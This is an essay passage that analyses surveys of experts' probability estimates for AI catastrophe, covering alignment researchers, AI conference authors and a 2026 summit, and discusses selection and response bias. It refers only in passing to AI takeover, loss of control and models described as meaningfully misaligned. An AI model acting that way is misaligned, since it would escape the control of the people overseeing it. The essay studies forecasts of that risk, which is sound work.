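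In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky had given a more specific reason for distrusting trends. Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, depends on human engineers. If minds that think a million times faster did the engineering, he would expect progress to speed up, though he couldn't say by how much. One reader objected that computers already did more and more of the chip design, and that this had only kept the doubling time from growing, because each generation was harder to design. The reader added that people who bet on the trend continuing had done better than those who bet against it. Yudkowsky couldn't think of a historical case that clearly tested reasoning about causes against extrapolating trends, so his preference for reasoning about causes didn't have a track record either.

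Yudkowsky's best example, in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, is the nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade Enrico Fermi that splitting uranium might release neutrons that would split more uranium, which would make a bomb possible. Fermi first replied "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by calling it a remote possibility, Fermi said "ten per cent". Rabi answered that this wasn't remote if they might die of it. Yudkowsky thinks even 10% was too low, because nothing in known physics counted against a chain reaction. Someone who had classed Szilard with people who think the fate of the world depends on them would have given an even lower estimate.

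The example shows that a badly chosen class can hide a real danger, but it's weak evidence that Szilard's way of reasoning usually works. We remember Szilard because he was right, and we rarely hear about scientists who reasoned the same way and were wrong. To judge the method, we would need to know how many of them there were. Yudkowsky also rejects any rule of reasoning that would doom a planet in real danger if its people followed it. Like Price's argument about cold fusion, this is a reason to investigate warnings, but it doesn't show how often they are true.

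Hanson denied that he was trying to end the discussion. He thought the two methods differ only in degree. An outside view relies on surface features that have proved useful in many cases, while an inside view relies on more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to show how well concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked when other people used them to make predictions. In an interview, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he said that small groups with unlikely views often build up a mass of detailed argument, while outsiders talk only about the basic idea. He gave the example of people who think the 9/11 attacks were a conspiracy, whose command of detail is no reason to believe them.

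But Hanson's own approach has failed too. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He also thought it was unlikely to arrive without much warning, because most innovation comes in small steps. Progress since then has made a century look far too long.

The two methods can be combined. A count can supply a starting probability, and a detailed argument can then change it by an amount that depends on how often false claims have arguments just as good. Suppose the count gives 2%, and 90% of true claims of this kind have an argument as good as the one on offer. If 30% of false claims do too, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the probability rises to 6%. If only 3% of false claims do, the ratio is 30 and the probability rises to 38%. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is about which of these two situations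 is closer to the truth, and evidence about Christmas shopping can't settle that. Freitas-Groff also recommends starting from the counts and then adjusting for the arguments, and ended up with higher probabilities than the counts alone gave.

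## What alignment researchers estimate

Alignment researchers have spent more time on the detailed arguments for AI catastrophe than any other group, and most probably found those arguments plausible before they started. Three surveys have collected probability estimates from them or from a wider group that includes many of them.

| Survey | Invited | Answers | What people estimated | Median | Mean |
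| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bensinger, 2021 | about 117 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021 | 135 | 75 | An existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| The same | 135 | 75 | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | not published | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

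### Two surveys from 2021

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote to people who worked on long-term AI questions at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. In his second question, the one in the table, he asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended.

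Answers to the second question varied a lot by employer. The median was 70% among the five people who said they worked at MIRI and 26% among those who named any other employer. That gap is 1.9 in log-odds, about the same as the gap between the 2026 summit and AI researchers at large. All these people worked on the subject, so studying it evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same estimate. But the MIRI group is tiny, and 17 of the 44 respondents didn't name an employer.

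Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett published their survey soon afterwards. They left out OpenAI and DeepMind, kept Bensinger's other four organisations, and added several research centres, some of which work mainly on policy. Their definition of catastrophe was wider than Bensinger's, since it included deliberate misuse and a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Their median estimate was a third of his, although a wider definition should produce a higher one.

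Bensinger and one of the other survey's organisers discussed possible reasons for the difference online. MIRI staff made up 19% of those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the other, but removing the five MIRI respondents only lowers his mean from 40% to 35%. Carlier and colleagues had people choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. A "drastically" worse future may also sound likelier than an "existential catastrophe", although the two phrases meant much the same thing in the surveys. Some of Bensinger's respondents also knew that he was worried himself, which may have influenced their answers.

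Two surveys of overlapping groups, published within weeks of each other, differ by 1.35 in log-odds. That is nearly three quarters of the gap between the summit and AI researchers at large, so differences in wording and invitation lists could account for much of that gap.

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that individual answers to Carlier and colleagues' survey ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Half of the respondents answered 10% or less, so the field includes people who think catastrophe is unlikely. Presumably they work on preventing it because of the stakes. The median answer rose from 10% to about 25% when respondents imagined a world without a directed effort to prevent catastrophe, so the lower figure partly reflects confidence in such work.

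Carlier and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened, and to divide the probability among five explanations and "other". The explanations included a sudden leap to superintelligence, a war and deliberate misuse. The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, but respondents disagreed strongly. Each explanation received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one explanation 5% or less.

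Alignment researchers who share a conclusion disagree about the reasons for it. This disagreement is evidence that they didn't all absorb the same story from the same founder. It isn't evidence against selection, because selecting people for their conclusion would also produce a group that agrees on it for different reasons.

About 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence explanation since their first year in the field. So people in the field do change their minds, though some may only have decided that a different kind of AI catastrophe would come first.

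### The 2026 summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible, runs the Summit on Existential Security for leaders in the field. It surveyed attendees in February 2026 and published the answers of the 59 who consented. Without a response rate, we can't tell how the missing answers might have changed the result. Some attendees work on policy or other catastrophic risks, so they are an imperfect sample of alignment researchers.

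The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent said most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still shaped the future, even if no people like those alive today remained.

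Such definitions can change an estimate substantially. In a comment, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies about a 9% chance of extinction following such a takeover.

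One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a cluster of ideas, given them memos by its central figures, and then polled them. He guessed that this cluster represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading any. The complaint about memos mainly concerned which risks deserve more money, but the complaint about invitations also applies to the probability estimates.

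Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI but don't expect human-level systems soon often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The usual boundary of the field therefore already depends on opinion.

### One questionnaire for four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups, which makes the groups' answers easier to compare (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They asked respondents to assume that machines would someday do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point.

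| Group | Invited | Answered | Existential catastrophe (mean) | Far beyond humans within 30 years (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 6% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% | 50% |

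None of these groups were alignment researchers, but the people at the general intelligence conferences were also united by a fringe claim, that AI research should return to its original goal of human-level machines. They gave catastrophe three or four times the probability that the two mainstream groups did. They also gave 28% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 20% among the most cited authors, so they weren't especially gloomy. They differed in expecting machines to go far beyond human ability, which makes extreme outcomes of both kinds more likely. An entry filter can therefore raise a group's estimate of catastrophe even when nobody joined because of the danger.

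The two groups with the higher estimates received 36% of the invitations but supplied 68% of the answers. Müller and Bostrom report an overall mean of 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers it to about 12%.

Some people also refused on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out what the majority who hadn't responded thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from the philosophy conference and the most cited authors and pressed each by personal email. The three who answered mostly expected human-level machines sooner than their groups did, so Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected such machines later. But this check relied on only three people and compared dates, not estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

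Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie, who questioned 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. No field of AI safety existed then to select or pay them. Serious concern can therefore arise without those influences, though "substantial" is too vague to convert into a probability.

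### An audience at Harvard

The Harvard study by Kestin and Soares shows how strong self-selection can be when people only have to attend a talk. About 180 people came to hear Soares, the president of MIRI, present the argument of his book, and 89 of them completed surveys before and after the talk. In the first survey, 93% of those 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

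By the bell-curve method used for philosophers of religion, the audience was about 0.95 standard deviations more concerned than the voters and 1.7 more than the undergraduates. The second figure is as large as most of those for philosophy of religion. (Both polls were at least a year older than the event, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates, so some of the difference may have other causes.)

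Before the talk, people's estimates did not differ significantly by how much they had already heard about the risk. Newcomers and self-described experts both started at around 50%. It is therefore hard to attribute the high starting figure to having studied the subject, although only 16 of the 89 people had heard little or nothing about it.

Soares spoke for 13 minutes. He and Kestin then talked for about 35 minutes, with Kestin raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. The 20-point rise in the median overstates the effect, because people answered in broad bands and the median moved up by only one band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same band. Of the 15 people who had already heard a little about the risk, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten experts, none moved up and two moved down.

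If this pattern holds more widely, hearing the case for danger raises people's estimates early and has little effect after that. A first-day survey of alignment recruits, who have mostly heard the case already, would miss most of the arguments' effect. The Harvard audience may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though the poll was anonymous.

### The people who spoke out in September 2026

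In September 2026 several safety researchers publicly estimated the risk of AI catastrophe. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said in a video that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

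These figures refer to different events and periods, and two of them are only lower limits. They also don't show what safety researchers in general believe, because they come only from people who chose to speak. As an invented example, suppose that the AI companies employ 1,000 safety researchers and that 200 of them put the risk above 10%. If one in 20 of those 200 speaks out, and one in 200 of the others, the public will hear from ten people who put the risk above 10% and four who put it below. Most speakers will be in the first group, although four fifths of the researchers are in the second. If 800 of the 1,000 put the risk above 10% and the rates of speaking out were the same, the public would hear from 40 of them and one of the others. A list of speakers isn't enough to tell these situations apart, because that also requires knowing how many people stayed silent and why.

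The way the statements came about makes this worse. Hubinger was replying in support of a colleague's warning. Nanda's video was part of a project by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to help people who worry about AI reach the public. A DeepMind researcher who put the risk at 1% would have had little reason to take part.

Public statements may also understate researchers' concern. In 2021 Bensinger suspected that optimists were more likely to publish estimates, because they sound like sober scientists when they call the risk small but worrying, whereas anyone who calls it probable sounds like a crackpot. One participant in that discussion remembered feeling uneasy about answering 65% in a survey where he expected reputable colleagues to say 10%. Another, who had collected about 15 earlier estimates, found that the estimate from Bensinger's survey was the fourth highest. But he doubted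 that fear of publicity explained this, since three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported Coxon's claim that the reticence continues and that senior people soften in the press what they say in private.

Critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. This doesn't fit Coxon well, since he said he had left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. But even if all the speakers are sincere, their views may not be representative of their colleagues' views.

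Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, made the more useful claim that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior people may know more about what the next models can do. They are also more likely to have joined when the field was small and entrants were more strongly selected for concern about AI, and a company founded on that concern may promote people who share it. Anthropic could check whether joining early explains the difference by comparing senior and junior staff who joined in the same year.

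### Selection, shared ties and long study

Selection alone could produce the summit's results. AI researchers' median answer to one wording of the 2023 AI Impacts question was 5%, and their mean, as Kestin and Soares note, was 16%. If their estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds, this gap implies a standard deviation of about 2.4. To model selection alone, we can remove everyone whose estimate is below 7% and assume that those who remain learn nothing more.

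| | AI researchers above 7% (calculated) | Summit attendees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 25% | 25% |
| Mean | 34% | 34% |
| Middle half | 13% to 50% | 14% to 50% |

The match is partly luck. The 7% threshold is the one that reproduces the summit's median, the two surveys used different questions and took place more than two years apart, and at least one attendee was below 7%. Still, the attendees could have given the same answers without knowing anything that AI researchers in general don't.

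The same calculation shows that belief can't be the main factor in who joins. About 44% of AI researchers would pass a 7% threshold, but far fewer work on catastrophic risk. If the field consisted of the most convinced 1% of AI researchers, its median estimate would be about 96%. The other things that lead people into the field, such as friends, a sense of duty or a job offer, select for extreme estimates much less strongly than that.

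Shared funding and friendships are harder to measure. Open Philanthropy had funded several of the organisations on both 2021 lists, and its own staff were among the people invited to answer. People who rely on the same funder, read the same memos and attend the same events can share a mistake without noticing it, so 59 answers from them are much weaker evidence than 59 independent ones. But the summit's other results don't suggest that attendees were exaggerating the danger to attract money for alignment. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, and only 15% put technical safety research among the areas that most needed significantly more resources. More attendees chose advocacy and policy, which many of them probably work on.

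The case for trusting alignment researchers is that they have read the objections, worked with the systems and had years to find mistakes in their own reasoning. Their answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, a wider spread than would be expected if they merely conformed to one another. Memos written for the event also contradicted one another on basic facts. Some attendees thought that alignment might be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned, in a way that would be existentially dangerous in more capable ones.

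But if experts who have studied the same evidence for years can't agree whether the risk is 5% or 95%, their study hasn't settled the question, and the average of their answers depends heavily on which experts are asked. The 2021 results for MIRI and everyone else show the same dependence on a smaller scale.

Changes in one person's estimate are more informative, because the entry filter can't cause them. By mid-November 2026, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If he meant the same event as in September, his odds had risen 2.7-fold in ten weeks. The day before Constantin's report, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported Christiano's view that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.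 After a decade in the field, he was evidently still responding to something, and in September he had cited the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. But this is a single case, and it made news because his estimate went up. A colleague whose estimate fell from 10% to 4% that autumn would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Whether growth has weakened the entry filter

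In 2021, a career in alignment was an unusual choice. By 2026, the broad view in memos from the summit was that the field was short of talent rather than money. One attendee wrote that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies, and considered this fine but not enough. An ambitious graduate can now join for the salary or the interesting work. In the threshold model, such recruits bring the members' median estimate closer to everyone else's.

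Concern about AI is also less unusual among AI researchers than it was. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Favouring a slowdown doesn't imply expecting a catastrophe, but someone who shares alignment researchers' worries no longer has to disagree with most colleagues to join the field.

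The surveys can't show whether the filter has weakened. The median rose if we compare the summit's 25% with Carlier and colleagues' 10%, but fell if we compare it with Bensinger's 30%. The summit also invited leaders, many of whom probably joined the field when the filter was stronger, so its survey would miss most of the effect of recent hiring. And AI has become much more capable since 2021, which could have raised everyone's estimates and offset any drop in the median caused by easier entry into the field.

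Marks's remark about seniority is consistent with newer recruits having passed a weaker filter, but it fits the other explanations just as well. A better test would compare the starting estimates of people who joined in different years. If the filter has weakened, people who joined in 2025 should have started with lower estimates than people who joined in 2015. The AI companies could collect these estimates from now on by surveying every new safety employee anonymously. They have complete staff lists, so they would know how many people didn't answer.

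## What AI researchers and computer scientists estimate

Most AI researchers chose their field for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, so the self-selection that affects alignment researchers barely affects them. Any self-selection among AI researchers probably works in the other direction, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a reason not to help build it. Response bias is the bigger problem with their estimates. Only a small share of AI researchers answer surveys, and those with strong views about the risk may be more or less likely than others to respond.

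### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the project's 2023 survey, and its journal version appeared in October 2025. The researchers emailed 20,066 people who had published at one of six venues in 2022, and 2,778 answered, 15% of those with working addresses.

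Everyone was asked to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Each person also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| Event | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
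| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The last two events are special cases of the second, so neither can be more likely than it, yet the median estimate for loss of control is twice as high as the median for the second event. People's preference for round numbers probably explains most of this difference, rather than the wording of the questions. If few people answer 7% or 8%, the median stays at 5% until half of the respondents answer 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%. The share who did so was 47% for the second event and 51% for loss of control, a gap that chance could produce in groups this small.

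The means show a clearer inconsistency. According to Kestin and Soares, the mean answer to the second question was 16.2%, while the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%. Because the assignment was random, the people who averaged 16.2% on one question must have averaged about 9% on the other. But the question with the lower mean assumes that the machines will exist, which ought to make a catastrophe more likely. Respondents probably gave lower answers to that question because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

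The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, as it was in 2023, but other measures of concern fell between the last two surveys. The mean dropped from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. On average, respondents became slightly less worried even though they expected more powerful AI sooner. The date by which they gave even odds that machines could surpass people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

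Respondents' other forecasts give reasons to doubt the precision of their estimates. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every job. The two questions are nearly the same, but the answers were 2047 and 2116. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability expected machines to master every task in half the time expected by those asked to name a probability for a given year. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but progress in mathematics has since been much faster than they forecast. Most respondents probably finished the whole survey in about 15 minutes. The 5% is therefore best understood as the quick impression of people who know the technology well, few of whom had studied this question.

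*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, also reports the results of the 2024 survey. Its subtitle describes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But even these answers are two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

### Who answered

The main objection to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), raised by a commenter called lilly, is that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered it differently. Grace replied at length to objections of this kind in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025.

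The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so a researcher who thought AI risk was silly had little reason to suspect the survey would cover it. Some people might have recognised the organisers, but in 2022 Grace had tried different logos and affiliations, including MIRI's, and noticed no systematic effect on the response rate, although she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

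Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end of the survey. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least worried. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, including them would lower the share of people giving it at least 5% from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%.

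Campaigners can't account for the survey result. Grace's best argument for this is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. People who have discussed a topic a few times at most are unlikely to answer a survey in order to campaign about it. About 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Even if all of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, removing them would still leave 53% of the others at 5% or more.

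A milder bias could still exist. People who have barely considered the risk may open the email because they find the future of AI exciting or slightly alarming. The people most hostile to the question have often thought about it a lot, so a check on those who had thought little wouldn't detect their absence. In 2024 Grace gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Twelve out of tens of thousands used it, and two said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research. One worried about helping the case for slowing AI down, and the other about drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve people are too few to tell how common such motives are.

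Researchers who said they had thought about the subject a lot gave a median estimate of 9%. The difference could come from what they learned or from concern they already had, as with familiarity in Field's 2025 survey. But their median was still much closer to their colleagues' than to the 25% median at the 2026 summit. If studying the question were enough to produce the summit's estimate, we would expect the AI researchers who had thought most about it to give estimates closer to 25%.

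The critics Scientific American interviewed in 2024 had other complaints. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at everything would be built. The question everyone received did include that assumption, but the three direct questions did not, and they produced similar or higher answers. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully, and the inconsistencies in their answers support him. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, did take part, and his answer is presumably still in the data. He later regretted participating because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

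Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that people with less email, who tend to be junior, were more likely to reply. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely as average to respond, but this seems to have made little difference to the results. Of those who did respond, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among people who had worked in their current field for 20 years or more. Mitchell also pointed out that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might have answered quite differently.

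Another complaint concerned AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and journalist who studies the movement, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with its influence. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. She later added that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce a bias she secretly wanted. This is a fair answer to the charge of rigging the result, but it doesn't address the charge that the funders' interests shaped the choice of questions. Grace defends that choice by arguing that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers consider the risk real.

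### How much response bias could matter

A simple correction shows how much the results depend on who replied. If people who hold some view are r times as likely to answer as people who don't, then

true odds = odds among respondents / r

Suppose 40% of respondents put the risk above 10%, a ratio of 40 to 60. If people with that view are twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true ratio is 20 to 60, and their true share is 25%. If they are half as likely to respond, the true ratio is 80 to 60, and their true share is 57%.

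A much smaller bias would change the headline figure. Because 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the true median would be below 5% if these people had been 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else. Differences of that size in response rates are common. Women, for example, answered at about two thirds of the average rate. Grace's evidence makes a large bias hard to believe, but it can't rule out one of this size.

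We can estimate how far below 5% the true median might be by using the bell curve from the comparison with the summit, in which AI researchers' estimates had a standard deviation of 2.4 in log-odds. Suppose a person whose estimate is one standard deviation higher is always r times as likely to answer. The respondents' estimates then form a bell curve with the same spread, but its centre is too high by 2.4 × ln r in log-odds. The respondents' median of 5% corresponds to a true median of about 2% if r is 1.5, and about 1% if r is 2.

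Bringing the researchers' median down to the superforecasters' 0.38% would require an r of 3. At an overall response rate of 15%, about 8% of typical researchers would have answered, compared with nearly three quarters of those who put the risk at around 30%. Such a large difference is very implausible, given that the invitation didn't mention risk. So response bias could explain a moderate part of the gap between AI researchers and superforecasters, but probably not most of it.

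Some independent evidence suggests that the 5% is on the high side. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and others of authors at two of the same conferences. It used the same five outcomes and had a somewhat better response rate, with 524 answers from 2,652 people. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Timing alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since AI Impacts found 5% both three years earlier and three years later. The difference may come from the other questions in each survey, from chance, or from the kind of person each survey attracted.

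With a response rate of 15%, the survey is almost useless to readers who prefer to assume nothing about the people who didn't answer. If 40% of respondents put the risk above 10%, they make up 6% of everyone contacted. Another 9% put it at 10% or below, and the other 85% didn't answer, so the true share of those contacted who put the risk above 10% could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

Narrowing this range would take a higher response rate rather than a larger survey. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50. If researchers picked 500 non-respondents at random and offered them enough for 80% to answer, and 40% of those who did put the risk above 10%, the true share among non-respondents would be between 32% and 52%, apart from sampling error. This would probably cost less than the original survey. A cheaper check would be to compare people who answered the first email with people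 who answered only after several reminders, since reluctant respondents may resemble people who never respond. Clearly lower estimates from the late respondents would suggest a real bias.

### The greatest worry and the probability

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers about their greatest worry and avoided asking for probabilities. They thought that asking for probabilities treats researchers as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They received 3,718 written answers and sorted them into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

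The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk made up 3.4% of answers, but Karanam, who did most of the sorting, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this figure "doesn't tell the full story". Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned human disempowerment. If all three categories count as worries about losing control to AI, they total at most 8.4%, depending on how much they overlap, which is still less than malicious use alone.

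Researchers can rank AI catastrophe low among their worries and still give estimates like those in the AI Impacts survey, as its respondents did. They rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserve over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh.

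Someone who really believed in a 5% chance of extinction and ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first, because 5% of eight billion people is 400 million, far more deaths than most people would attribute to misinformation. Most people don't rank their worries like that, and many care more about harms they already see or could do something about. But the low ranking may also mean that some of those who write 5% on a form don't believe it firmly enough for it to affect what they worry about or work on. When AI Impacts described the problem of AI that does exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

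The conclusion that researchers see AI as fairly normal technology fits what they mostly think about, and 87% of respondents said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. But this does not show that they expect AI to remain normal, since about half agreed that human-level general AI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

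The UCL survey's response rate is 7.6% in the paper and 4% in Grace's FAQ. Both figures are correct because they measure different things.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People emailed | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Answers that the organisers analysed | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |
| Payment | $50 | none |

O'Donovan and colleagues count everyone who started the survey, but they analysed only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, which excluded about a fifth of the 5,318 who finished. The 15% for AI Impacts is slightly higher than the 13.8% here because it leaves out addresses that didn't work. On either measure, AI Impacts got responses from a larger share of the people it contacted. UCL also surveyed a wider group, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists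 who study it.

Only 4% of those surveyed responded, but the 3.4% figure would stay low even if the sample were considerably biased. If people whose greatest worry is extinction were half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would still be only 6.6%. For it to be 15%, they would have to be one-fifth as likely to answer. The conclusion that few researchers worry most about extinction is therefore safer than the conclusion that half of them put its probability at 5% or more, even though the first conclusion comes from the survey with the lower response rate.

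### Computer scientists in general

Surveys of neighbouring groups mostly measure attitudes, which are hard to convert into probabilities. The table uses summaries of four such surveys by Grace and colleagues and O'Donovan and colleagues.

| Who answered | Number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural language processing researchers (2022) | 327 of 6,323 | 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war |
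| Computer science professors (Generation Lab, 2023) | 216 | 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI", and 17% were pessimistic |
| Members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | 475 | 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general AI |
| AI scientists (Bao and others, 2025) | 2,352 | 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public |

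The professors' optimism is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can be optimistic and still consider a catastrophe quite possible. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% might or might not call it "plausible", so the 64% of language researchers who disagreed with the statement could include many such people.

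The view that current methods won't lead to general AI is more relevant, because it affects when a catastrophe could happen. A researcher who thinks AI needs another breakthrough has good reason to give a low probability of catastrophe in the next ten years, but less reason to give a low probability for the century. New models can also overturn this view quickly.

General computing skill should help more with some parts of estimating the risk of AI catastrophe than with others. A specialist in databases or computer graphics knows how often software does something its programmers didn't intend, and how hard it is to secure a large system. But a modern AI model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, so experience with ordinary software may be a poor guide to it. The risk also depends on whether companies would notice a dangerous system in time and whether governments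 would act on a warning, which aren't questions about computing.

In the old surveys about ESP, the psychologists, who had the most relevant skill, were much more sceptical than the natural scientists. Technical standing has no comparable effect on estimates of AI risk. AI researchers with 10,000 or more citations are about as likely as other respondents to give an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. Everyone who publishes at these conferences may already have the technical knowledge that matters. But it seems at least as likely that technical knowledge doesn't settle the question, so people fall back on their general outlook.

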